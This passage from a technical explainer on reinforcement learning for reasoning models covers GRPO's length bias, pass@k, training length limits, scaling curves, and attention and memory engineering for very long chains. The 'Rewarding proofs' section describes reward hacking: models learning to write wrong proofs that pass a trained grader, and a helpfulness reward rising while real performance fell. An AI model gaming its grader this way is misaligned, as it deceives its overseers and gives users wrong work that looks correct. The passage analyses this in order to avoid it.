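The natural explanation is that longer attempts are right more often. GRPO reinforces whatever distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones, and if that includes greater length, the model will write more. *Cliff* (2026) derives that GRPO pushes towards longer answers exactly when the correct attempts in a group are longer, on average, than the wrong ones.

To see why, suppose the correct attempt in the group of four is 3,000 tokens long and the three wrong ones average 2,000. Multiplying each attempt's advantage by its length and summing gives 1.73 × 3,000 − 3 × 0.58 × 2,000, or about +1,730. If the correct attempt were 1,000 tokens long, the total would be about −1,730, and training would favour shorter answers. But this sum gives every token its attempt's full advantage, without dividing by length.

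*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival explanation based on that division. Because GRPO divides by $L_i$, a wrong attempt of 10,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong attempt of 1,000 tokens does. Training therefore favours longer wrong answers, but it also favours shorter correct ones, which get a larger boost per token. Which effect is stronger depends on how often the model succeeds, so training on hard questions, where most attempts fail, should push it towards longer answers even if the extra text is useless.

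Liu and colleagues also found the division in five popular open-source versions of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where dividing by length is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

To test the idea, they removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation and named the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". In the group of four, the advantages become 0.75 and −0.25, and a token counts the same in a long attempt as in a short one. They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on MATH problems with each version. Under both, answers grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, answers kept getting longer under the original GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited their length. On separate tests, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers and was no less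 accurate. At least in this model, then, some of the growth accompanied better results and some was an artefact of the formula.

*DAPO* tackled the same problem in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. Its version pools the tokens from all the attempts in a group and divides by their total number. The researchers' complaint about the original was slightly different. Because each token in a long attempt carried so little weight, training learned too little from good long attempts and failed to suppress the gibberish and repetition in bad ones. They added this correction along with several others, one after another:

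| Training method, each row adding to the one above | AIME 2024 score |
| --- | ---: |
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore attempts that hit the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalise attempts that come close to the length limit | 41 |
| Weight all tokens equally | 42 |
| Replace questions whose attempts are all right or all wrong | 50 |

Equal weighting added only one point, although the researchers report that it made training more stable and the growth in length healthier. Replacing the questions the model learned nothing from added eight points. Fixing the length bias evidently affects the length of the model's answers more than its score.

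Some later work finds that the bias is small in GRPO. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effects of right and wrong attempts roughly balance within a training step, and that the bias is more harmful in GSPO, a variant that applies clipping to whole attempts. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers from 281 tokens to 295 and left correct ones at 212. Liu and colleagues predict this pattern, but the increase was 5%, measured on 100 school arithmetic problems.

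It is unclear how much of R1-Zero's growth came from the bias. DeepSeek's paper writes the objective with each attempt as a single unit and shows no division by length. Liu and colleagues and *DAPO* attribute the version with the division to DeepSeek's earlier paper introducing GRPO. *DAPO* also says that DeepSeek withheld key details of its training. According to Guo and colleagues, length is also influenced by how the algorithm penalizes the model for drifting from its reference copy. PPO normally applies this penalty at every token, which in effect penalizes long answers, and GRPO applies it differently.

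Experiments with other rewards and tasks suggest that length isn't valuable in itself. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), rewarding length directly made answers much longer but left accuracy almost unchanged. In *Rank-R1* (2025), models trained to rank documents by relevance earned higher rewards without their answers getting noticeably longer. The researchers suggest that the task was too simple to need long reasoning, and that their models, already trained to follow instructions, reasoned adequately from the start.

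A reward can also favour length by accident. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) used a trained model, instead of a program, to score chat answers. The average answer doubled from 1,171 tokens to 2,343 under GRPO. It stayed at 1,178 when the reward was adjusted for length, and quality improved as much or more, so almost all of the extra length in that experiment was unnecessary.

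### Backtracking and checking in models before training

GRPO can only reinforce what the model already writes at least occasionally. So where did the checking in R1-Zero come from?

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, for example, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models received the same training for 250 steps. Qwen's answers became much longer at around step 30 and its accuracy ended near 60%, while Llama's reached only about 30%.

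The researchers looked for four habits in the models' text: checking results, abandoning an approach that fails, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. To test whether this explained the difference, they trained Llama on example solutions that displayed the habits, then applied the same reinforcement learning. Llama then matched Qwen.

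They added two controls. In one, the example solutions showed the habits but reached wrong answers, and Llama did just as well as with correct ones. In the other, placeholder tokens replaced the reasoning in the examples, at the same length as the real solutions, and Llama stayed at 30–35%. This agrees with the older experiment in which printing a row of dots before the answer didn't help. Llama had lacked the habits, and neither extra tokens nor correct examples could account for its improvement.

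During reinforcement learning, models already trained on examples of all four habits came to backtrack and check their work more often, but to set subgoals and work backwards less often. Late in training, Qwen also began to leave out explicit remarks, such as noting that a product was too high, and tried one combination after another until something worked. A count of words like "check" would miss this kind of checking.

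Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 MATH questions and found that it too showed a fair amount of self-reflection, including "wait" and "aha", before any reinforcement learning. This may have come from its training data. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the data included some web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say they didn't include these deliberately. R1-Zero was trained from this base model, so it isn't clean evidence that reinforcement learning can produce self-reflection in a model that had none.

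*DAPO* seems to disagree, reporting that checking and backtracking were virtually absent early in training and that entirely new modes of reasoning emerged. But a habit that appears in one attempt out of a thousand looks absent to anyone who reads a few dozen, while in training that generates millions of attempts, it appears thousands of times and can be reinforced each time.

Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its reflective answers weren't reliably more accurate.

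### Does training add ability or make existing ability more reliable?

If models already had the habits before reinforcement learning, they may also have been able to reach the solutions. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* with a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of a model's k attempts is right.

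To see why k matters, imagine ten problems. A base model solves each of them 1% of the time, so its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, is about 92%. After training, the model solves eight of them half the time and the other two never. Its pass@1 has risen to 40% and its pass@256 has fallen to 80%. The trained model is far more useful, but only the base model can solve the last two problems.

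Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one of their own training runs, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) declined. Their calculations for two AIME problems also showed that the base model was already likely to produce the trained model's answers.

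A model with hundreds of attempts can guess a number, so the researchers read the base model's successful attempts at the AIME problems it rarely solved. They found at least one valid chain of reasoning for five of six problems, leaving out a seventh as ambiguous. The result was the same in programming, where guessing is hardly possible because a solution must pass a set of tests.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary training might have this limit. A model never solves the problems just beyond its reach, so there are no successful attempts to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a group of sixteen attempts contains a success only 1.6% of the time. Training also makes the model's attempts more alike, which can eliminate rare solutions it used to find. The paper proposes a curriculum, which structures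 training so that the model starts to earn rewards on problems it could not solve before.

Other results suggest that reinforcement learning can expand the set of problems a model can solve. ProRL, a 2025 project, reported this expansion after training for much longer than usual, especially where the model had started out weak. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs. The trained model outperformed the original at every k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. With 256 attempts, it solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 85.7% for the original model. Thirty-three problems were solvable only after training, and one only before.

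These results don't directly conflict, because *AuXSpec* started from a model that had already learned from examples of the task, while Yue and colleagues' main mathematical comparison used raw base models. The gap also shrank from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so the earlier model might catch up with more attempts. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result. Training can probably do both, and the balance seems to depend on how weak the model is at the task and how long the training lasts.

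The starting model matters in either case. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used chess models that first learned from human play and then improved through reinforcement learning. Results at large k kept improving with more of the initial learning. Liu and colleagues found that the choice of prompt can also inflate the gains in small experiments. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five mathematics tests when given the bare question, but 7.9% when the question was placed inside DeepSeek's standard instruction. A training run that begins with that instruction therefore improves scores partly by recovering ability that the instruction had suppressed.

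The distinction between new ability and more reliable ability matters less for very long runs. If an argument needs 100 steps, and training raises the chance of getting each one right from 90% to 99%, the chance of completing the argument rises from 0.0027% to 37%. The base model could produce the same argument, but it would need about 38,000 attempts on average. At several hundred steps, no realistic number of attempts would be enough, so a model that had only become more reliable would seem to have gained a new ability.

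### Length limits during training

Every training run needs a limit on the length of an attempt, and how it treats attempts that reach the limit can determine whether a model learns to write long chains at all. A chain that reaches the limit has no final answer and so counts as wrong, even if the reasoning was sound and nearly finished. This discourages long reasoning on the problems that need it. In *DAPO*, ignoring such attempts during training raised the AIME score from 30 to 36.

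*DAPO* then added a gradual penalty for length. Attempts of up to 16,384 tokens receive no penalty. Beyond that, it grows steadily, reaching 0.5 at 18,432 tokens and 1 at 20,480, where the system cuts the attempt off. Since a correct answer earns 1, a correct attempt that only just fits within the limit receives a total reward of 0. Training therefore favors finishing in time, without a sudden drop in reward at the limit.

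Another approach is to raise the limit in stages. Early attempts tend to be short, so a low limit reduces accuracy only slightly and saves compute. Developers raise the limit once successful attempts start to reach it. R1-Zero's limit rose at step 8,200, and DeepScaleR, a 2025 project that trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, also raised its limit in stages. The jump in R1-Zero's accuracy probably has two causes. Some chains that the old limit would have cut off could now finish, which improved accuracy immediately, and training could then reinforce those chains, which improved it more slowly.

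Training in stages can also shorten reasoning. *Know When to Stop* (2026) lists several methods for shortening reasoning, including ThinkPrune, which repeatedly tightens the length limit. The paper criticises all of them for using the number of tokens as a measure of wasted effort, since this penalises long reasoning even on hard problems that need it. Length does not always rise steadily even without such pressure, and in *DAPO*'s runs it stalled or fell for considerable periods.

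### Rewarding proofs

Nearly all of these experiments depend on a final answer that a program can check. *DAPO* rewrote its mathematics problems so that every answer was a whole number. If the original answer was 11 − 2√6, the new version gave the form k − m√n and asked for k + m + n, which is 19. DeepSeek left proofs out of its training data because they are hard to check. But research mathematics usually requires a proof, and checking a final number could not have shown that the unit distance argument was correct.

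One solution is to have the model write proofs in a formal language, so that a program can check every step. This gives a reliable reward, but only for mathematics that someone has translated into the language. For proofs in ordinary prose, developers need a second model trained to grade them. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) uses both kinds of reward for general tasks. Answers that can be checked are marked right or wrong, and a grader built on a 72-billion-parameter model scores open-ended answers from −5 to 5.

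Training keeps making the model better at writing whatever the grader accepts, so the model will learn to write wrong proofs that pass. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct proofs and only 5% of wrong ones, and 1% of the model's proofs are correct. Out of 10,000 attempts, the grader accepts 95 correct proofs and 495 wrong ones, so 84% of the proofs that training reinforces are wrong. If the grader accepted only 0.1% of wrong proofs, that share would fall to about 9%. Harder problems need a stricter grader because fewer of the model's proofs are correct.

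DeepSeek saw something like this when it used a trained grader to score helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell. In the final stage of training DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore used such rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

DeepSeekMath-V2, a later DeepSeek model, is the best-known open attempt to overcome the problem for proofs. It combines a trained proof grader with self-verification, in which the model also assesses its own proof and gets a higher reward if the assessment is accurate. The model can therefore increase its reward by looking for errors before it submits a proof and admitting those it can't fix. This encourages the model to write out checks more directly than a reward for the final answer does, and it should lengthen the working on hard proofs.

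### Scaling curves

Developers would like to know how much more training will help before they pay for it. Khatri and colleagues proposed a formula for this in 2025, in a study known as ScaleRL. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives it as

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where R is the model's performance after C units of training compute. $R_0$ is where it starts, A is the ceiling it approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which it has made half the possible gain, and B controls how sharply it rises. According to *CoScale-RL* (2026), Khatri and colleagues found that the early part of such a curve can predict a run's final accuracy.

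Other researchers use a simpler rule in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount, with no ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that both rules fit the data from training runs almost perfectly. Predictions up to twice the compute were very reliable in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning.

The choice of formula matters more when predicting results at much higher compute. Take a model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, B = 1 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 1,000 GPU-hours. The first formula gives 40.0% at 1,000 hours and 46.7% at 2,000. If we fit the simpler rule to those two points, it predicts 53.3% at 4,000 hours, close to the first formula's 52.0%. At 10,000 hours, the simpler rule predicts 62.1%, which is above the ceiling, while the first formula gives 56.4%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* notes that the levelling-off usually appears only late in training,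 beyond what most researchers can afford, so small experiments often can't show which rule is right.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) studies how to allocate a given amount of compute. It finds that the best model size, batch size (the number of attempts behind each update) and learning rate (the size of each update) follow power laws, so a team can measure them in small training runs and extrapolate to large ones. These curves don't predict how long the model's answers will become, because they relate performance to total training compute, and a developer can use the same amount on many short attempts or fewer long ones.

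### From a hundred pages to several hundred

Even the largest of these open experiments trained on attempts shorter than the longest frontier runs.

| Training run | Parameters in the model | Longest attempt allowed, in tokens | Pages |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Yue and colleagues' comparison of algorithms | 7 billion | 8,192 | 12 |
| *DAPO* | 32 billion | 20,480 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, to step 8,200 | 671 billion | 32,768 | 49 |
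| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, after step 8,200 | 671 billion | 65,536 | 98 |

*UloRL* (2025) adopted *DAPO*'s equal weighting of tokens to train models on ultra-long outputs, so some of these techniques were meant to work on longer chains. But the causes of growth in length may change with scale. The length bias is strongest when most attempts fail, and a frontier developer may have corrected it long ago or may use an algorithm that never had it. A developer that trains on proofs or research problems also needs different rewards from the ones that produced R1-Zero.

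The limits in the table leave open how a model could reason at greater length than its training allowed. In R1-Zero's training, no attempt longer than 65,536 tokens could earn a reward. A coherent argument of 200,000 tokens from a model trained that way would be about three times as long as anything it was rewarded for. The OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture may have trained on attempts of that length, applied what it learned on shorter ones, or continued past its limit by summarising its earlier work. The open experiments are compatible with all three.

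## Engineering reports: how systems keep very long runs affordable and coherent

Developers limit the length of attempts in training partly because each page of a chain of thought takes more computation and memory than the page before it. Companies that release open-weight models have published detailed reports on how they reduce this use of computation and memory. Some of their methods also restrict how much of its earlier work a model can use.

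### Why each page costs more than the last

Each layer of a transformer turns every token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer compares its query with the keys of all the tokens so far, and mixes in more of a token's value the better its key matches. This is attention. Token 1,000 takes 1,000 comparisons and token 200,000 takes 200,000, so a chain of n tokens takes

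$$1 + 2 + \cdots + n \approx \frac{n^2}{2}.$$

A chain of 200,000 tokens needs about 20 billion comparisons for each set of queries in each layer, and a chain twice as long needs four times as many.

The rest of the network does the same amount of work on each token however long the text is. Let c be the length at which attention costs as much as everything else. The total cost of n tokens is then proportional to

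$$n + \frac{n^2}{2c}.$$

If c is 100,000, a chain of 20,000 tokens requires 22,000 units and a chain of 200,000 tokens requires 400,000, which is about 18 times as many units for ten times the length.

The system also stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the text. A server works on many chains at once, and their caches share its memory, so if every chain is ten times longer, only a tenth as many fit. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Markovian Thinker* that this also slows generation. Each chain has ten times as many tokens, and the server produces tokens at a tenth of the speed, so the work takes about a hundred times as long.

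### The memory for a 200,000-token chain

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives the configuration of a current open-weight model in enough detail to calculate the size of its cache. Each stored entry contains 512 four-bit numbers, which take 256 bytes, and scaling factors, which take another 32. A smaller key, which the model uses to search its context, adds 68 bytes, for a total of 356 bytes per entry.

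A conventional model with 40 layers would store 40 entries for each token, one per layer. V4.1-Flash stores two and a half:

- The first two layers look only at the last 128 tokens.
- The next 18 layers form three groups of six. Each group shares one set of entries, and each entry covers two tokens, which comes to 1.5 entries per token.
- The last 20 layers all share one entry per token.

The cache for 200,000 tokens is therefore

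$$200{,}000 \times 2.5 \times 356 \text{ bytes} = 178 \text{ million bytes},$$

or 178 megabytes. Every layer also keeps uncompressed entries for the latest 128 tokens, but these add only a few megabytes at any length.

DeepSeek reports a 437-fold reduction since its first model. The other figures in this table follow from that ratio and the roughly fourfold reduction since V4-Flash.

| Model | Bytes per token | 200,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
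| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| DeepSeek-V1 | about 389,000 | 78 GB | 389 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3,600 | 0.7 GB | 3.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 | 0.18 GB | 0.89 GB |

At V1's rate, a single 300-page chain would nearly fill the 80 GB of memory on an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, before counting the model itself. The same memory could hold more than 400 such chains at V4.1-Flash's rate.

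### How a few long attempts hold up training

Long attempts can also leave hardware idle during reinforcement learning. In the simplest arrangement, each training step has the model write a batch of attempts and updates the model only after all of them finish. R1-Zero's batches had 512 attempts. If 510 of them take 5,000 tokens each and two take 100,000 each, then at 50 tokens a second the 510 finish in 100 seconds, but the last two take over half an hour. The hardware is almost idle for 95% of the step. *Iris* (2026), which describes the training of a search agent, reports that a few sessions ran far longer than the rest and stalled the whole step.

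*Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an early remedy. The training system generates only part of a long attempt in one training step, saves the unfinished text and resumes it in a later step. According to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), these partial rollouts made training practical with a context of 128,000 tokens (about 190 pages), nearly twice R1-Zero's final limit.

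The drawback is that the model changes between steps. At 16,000 tokens per step, a 128,000-token attempt takes eight steps, and the model is updated seven times before the attempt is finished. An earlier version of the model therefore wrote the opening pages, and training on them as if the current version had written them can change the model in the wrong direction. In *APRIL* (2025), about 40% of the attempts in each step contained text from earlier versions.

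The usual correction is to weight each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.02 to 0.01, it counts half as much. *Iris* caps these weights so that a few tokens can't dominate an update. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a different safeguard, which drops unsuccessful attempts from the update if the current model would be too unlikely to write them.

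*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, describes pausing all unfinished attempts once enough have finished to train on. DeepSeek now generates attempts asynchronously in nearly all of its reinforcement learning. The system keeps a set number in progress by starting new ones as others finish, and it can interrupt them at any token to update the model. A resumed attempt uses its saved cache of keys and values, even though an older version of the model computed them.

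*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that DeepSeek arrived at its method through some trial and error. Sending out questions in whole batches made the training measurements fluctuate wildly. When the system waited for every attempt at one question to finish before starting another, the longest attempt in each group delayed it. DeepSeek settled on counting finished attempts regardless of which question they belonged to.

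Asynchronous generation can also bias a model towards short reasoning. Short attempts finish first, so they dominate the early batches, and the model may learn to be brief for reasons unrelated to accuracy. DeepSeek therefore discards some of the short attempts that finish early. It also leaves out tokens generated by model versions that are too old.

Raising the length limit in stages during training also saves compute. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* reports that training DeepScaleR this way took about 3,800 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 70,000 if it had been trained at the full length throughout. But Aghajohari and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that training in stages lowers final performance.

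### Setting a price on length

Developers can also save money by training the model to write less. V4.1-Flash learned to do this at different levels of effort. Each training prompt contained a number b from 1 to 100, and the system deducted a penalty from the reward for every reasoning token. The size of the penalty per token was proportional to

$$k(b) = k_0\, e^{-(b-b_{\min})/\tau},$$

where $b_{\min}$ is the lowest effort level used in training and τ controls how quickly the penalty shrinks as effort rises. If $b_{\min}$ were 50 and τ were 25, a chain that lost 0.2 of its reward at effort 50 would lose only about 0.03 at effort 100. Training compared attempts only with others at the same effort level, so a short attempt at low effort never competed with a long one at high effort.

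DeepSeek's customers choose between "low", "high" and "max", which correspond to efforts of 50, 75 and 100. The "max" setting therefore makes the model reason the way it learned to when training penalized extra tokens only lightly, rather than just allowing a longer response. OpenAI and Anthropic offer similar settings but may use different training for them.

Such penalties can greatly affect length. DeepSeek trained V3.2 with a stricter penalty to limit costs and waiting times, and an experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale, with a weaker one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that on programming contest problems the standard model averaged 42,000 output tokens and the variant averaged 77,000, or 115 pages.

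### Linear and hybrid attention

A linear attention layer stores a table of fixed size, whereas an ordinary attention layer stores a key and a value for every token. The linear layer adds each new token's contribution to the table and reads from it when processing later tokens. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, the table has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. An ordinary layer would store 256 numbers per token, or about 51 million for a chain of 200,000 tokens. With linear attention, the computation for each new token also stays the same however long the chain gets.

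Because all the tokens share one table, the layer can't always recover one of them exactly. *MiniMax-01* (2025), from the Chinese company MiniMax, reports that a model using only this kind of attention was poor at retrieving information. The company switched to a hybrid in which every eighth layer uses ordinary attention.

MiniMax then trained a reasoning model with this design. It calculated in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) that the model needs less than half as much computation as DeepSeek-R1 to write 64,000 tokens, and about a quarter as much to write 100,000. Computation still grows with the square of the length in one in eight of the hybrid's layers.

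MiniMax's reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 GPUs, which cost about $535,000 to rent. The company first limited each attempt to 40,000 tokens, then raised the limit 8,000 tokens at a time to 80,000, or about 120 pages. It raised the limit only when, among other signs, the longest 1% of attempts were approaching it. Between the 40,000-token and 80,000-token versions, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 83.3% to 86.0%, and the score on a programming test rose from 62.3% to 65.0%. The later version was also trained more and on harder problems, so length may not explain the whole gain.

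Long training runs of this kind ran into several problems:

- The software that generated text and the software that trained the model assigned noticeably different probabilities to the same tokens, and the reward would not rise. More precise arithmetic in the final layer fixed this.
- Some attempts fell into loops. MiniMax cut off any attempt with 3,000 consecutive tokens that the model had each given a probability above 99%.
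- Late in training at each length limit, the ends of long attempts turned into garbled text. MiniMax traced this to wrong attempts, which grew longer faster than correct ones, so that most of the training signal on the last pages came from failures.

MiniMax also found that GRPO's clipping excluded rare words such as "wait" and "recheck" from much of the training, which hindered long reasoning. MiniMax changed the algorithm so that every token contributes to training.

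### Sparse attention

Sparse attention keeps an entry for each token or small group of tokens but reads only a few entries at each step. In DeepSeek-V3.2, a small component called an indexer scores every earlier token, and the main attention reads only the 2,048 with the highest scores. At token 200,000, that is about 1% of the text. Over a 200,000-token chain, the number of full comparisons falls from 20 billion to about 0.4 billion.

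The indexer has to learn which tokens to select. DeepSeek started from a model with ordinary attention and first trained only the indexer to predict where that model's attention went. It then trained the whole model with sparse attention on another 944 billion tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports no substantial loss on short or long tasks compared with the earlier model. On an independent test of reasoning over long documents, the sparse model scored four points higher.

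However, the indexer still compares each new token with every earlier one. *IndexCache* (2026) notes that each of these operations takes about a tenth of the compute of one in the main attention, but that the total grows with the square of the length. Assuming that ratio, total attention compute at 200,000 tokens falls about eightfold, although the main attention alone does nearly fifty times less work.

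Later designs also reduce the indexer's work. DeepSeek-V4 merges neighbouring tokens into one entry before searching. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, at a context of a million tokens, the larger version needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs. But *SPIN* (2026) found that the indexer still accounted for much of the delay between tokens at contexts of 512,000 to a million tokens. *SPIN* increased the system's output by 13.9% by using earlier scores to predict which parts of the context to skip.

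In V4.1-Flash, only four of the 40 layers search the whole context. Four more search a shortlist of up to 16,384 positions from an earlier layer, and 30 reuse another layer's selection. As a result, increasing the context from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the computation per token by only a quarter.

The evidence on accuracy is more mixed for this design. Before reinforcement learning, V4.1-Flash scored 45.2 on LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long texts. That is slightly above V4-Flash's 44.7 but well below the 51.5 of V4-Pro, a larger model that uses more memory. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes the new model's performance as fully on par with its predecessors, which doesn't fit this result. V4-Pro uses about three times as many parameters per token as the new model does when writing, so the gap may come from model size rather than attention.

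### Reasoning in fixed chunks

A more radical approach is to delete old reasoning. Aghajohari and colleagues trained a model to think in chunks of about 8,000 tokens, or 12 pages. At the end of each chunk, the system clears the context and starts again with the question, the first hundred tokens of the model's reasoning (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens of the chunk. The model has to learn to write down, near the end of each chunk, whatever it will need later.

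If the carried-over text were negligibly short, a chain of 200,000 tokens would take 25 chunks. The attention comparisons would be

| Arrangement | Calculation | Comparisons |
| --- | --- | ---: |
| One chain | 200,000² ÷ 2 | 20 billion |
| 25 separate chunks | 25 × 8,000² ÷ 2 | 0.8 billion |

which is a 25-fold reduction. With 4,000 tokens carried over, each chunk after the first adds only 4,000 new ones. The chain then takes 49 chunks and about 1.6 billion comparisons, and the reduction is about 13-fold.

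Total computation falls by less, since the rest of the network still has to process every token. In the earlier example, attention makes up half the computation for a 200,000-token chain, so removing nearly all of it would roughly halve the total. But rereading the carried-over text would cancel that saving, because the system would process almost twice as many tokens. The net saving depends on the model. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model in these experiments, chunking began to save computation at around 32,000 tokens and used one-seventeenth as much at a million. Chunking also keeps the cache at a constant size. The researchers estimated that training with chains averaging 96,000 tokens would take one H100 chip 7 months with chunks and 27 months without.

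Trained with a limit of 24,000 tokens, the chunked model matched or beat an ordinary one on competition mathematics. When the researchers let both models write more than they had in training, the ordinary model stopped improving at about its training limit, while the chunked one kept improving up to 128,000 tokens. To solve some problems, it needed as many as 140,000 tokens, or about 210 pages, nearly six times its training limit.

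Chunking could help explain how a model can write a longer chain than any it was trained on. A chunked model never has more than about 8,000 tokens in its context, so page 200 looks much like page 10. However, the result comes from a small model on competition problems. The researchers couldn't afford to train larger ones, but they ran two existing models, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters, in chunks of 16,000 tokens without further training, and both kept most or all of their accuracy.

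### Compaction and notes

In compaction, the model writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that, rather than from the most recent text as in chunked reasoning. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes the coding model as the company's first to be "natively trained" to work across several context windows in this way, over millions of tokens in a single task (a million tokens is about 1,500 pages). OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) repeats the statement, but OpenAI has not published how the training works.

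A summary of a mathematical argument might keep the current goal, the lemmas proved so far and a list of failed approaches. It would probably omit the lemmas' proofs and exactly where each approach failed. A model that later doubts a lemma has to prove it again, and it may retry a failed approach because the summary doesn't record why it failed.

Losses also build up. If each compaction has a 95% chance of keeping a particular fact, the fact has a 60% chance of surviving ten compactions and a 13% chance of surviving forty.

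An agent that can use files can avoid this gradual loss by keeping notes in a separate file. It can save a full proof and reread it word for word two hundred pages later. But the model has to identify the proof as worth saving at the time, and its summary has to mention the file.

Training a model to summarise well is difficult. *FoldAct* (2025) explains that a summary, unlike an ordinary reasoning step, changes what the model will see afterwards. A bad summary may cause a failure only much later, which makes the cause hard to trace. Summaries are also a small part of the text, so under ordinary training they contribute only a small part of the signal the model learns from.

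*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that opens a separate branch for each subtask and, when the subtask is done, replaces the branch with a short summary of its outcome. The researchers trained the agent with extra rewards for dividing up tasks sensibly. On research and software tasks, it did as well as or better than an agent that kept its full history, with a tenth of the text in its active context. It also did significantly better than agents that relied on summarizing their history.

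Some systems keep the reasoning intact and compress other material. In *Iris*, a second model summarises the web pages the agent finds, and nothing else in the context is cut. The agent therefore trains on exactly the text it sees in use.

DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps its reasoning through a series of tool calls and discards it only when the user writes again. Its predecessor R1 discarded its reasoning whenever a new message arrived, so an agent had to think through the whole problem again after every tool call. In V3.2, the calls and their results stay in the context even after the reasoning is discarded, so the model still has anything it saved or looked up with a tool.

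Managing the context can greatly improve results. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches, more than 20% of V3.2's attempts exceeded its 128,000-token window. The model scored 51.4% without context management and 67.6% with it. The alternative is to enlarge the window. DeepSeek extended the context to a million tokens in V4.1-Flash's reinforcement learning, and performance on very long programming tasks kept improving. Those contexts also include files and program output, so they are not equivalent to a 1,500-page chain of thought.

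### How well models use distant text

A long window is useful only if the model can find what it needs in it. One common test, OpenAI's MRCR, puts several similar items in a long text and asks the model for a particular one. *MiniMax-M1* gives results as of mid-2025:

| Model | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 | 58.8 |
| MiniMax-M1, 40,000-token version | 76.1 | 58.6 |
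| MiniMax-M1, 80,000-token version | 73.4 | 56.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 56.5 | not given |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 51.5 | not given |

MiniMax-M1 nearly matched the best model in the comparison, so its hybrid attention evidently didn't prevent it from retrieving distant items. But both it and Gemini did much worse at a million tokens than at 128,000. MiniMax-M1's scores at both lengths fell slightly after it was trained to write longer reasoning chains.

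These tests use text that someone else prepared. A model's own chain of thought may be easier to search, because the model can restate important results as it goes, or harder, because the chain contains many earlier attempts that the model has since replaced but that look like the final version. Few of the engineering reports test this directly.

The closest test is a crossword experiment by Aghajohari and colleagues, who wanted a task that would break chunked reasoning. They chose crosswords because the solver must keep track of every word already in the grid. Models with no training in chunked reasoning stayed competitive with ordinary reasoning but showed clear limits, since they lost access to any word they failed to carry over. A long proof that depends on many separate lemmas makes similar demands. In the competition problems where chunking did well, the model may need to remember only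 a few intermediate results.

Failures in long runs provide further evidence. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the model often checked the same work repeatedly during tool-based tasks until it ran out of context, which lowered its scores. The earlier checks were still in the context window, so access to them wasn't enough to stop the repetition.

### Which methods are in use in frontier products

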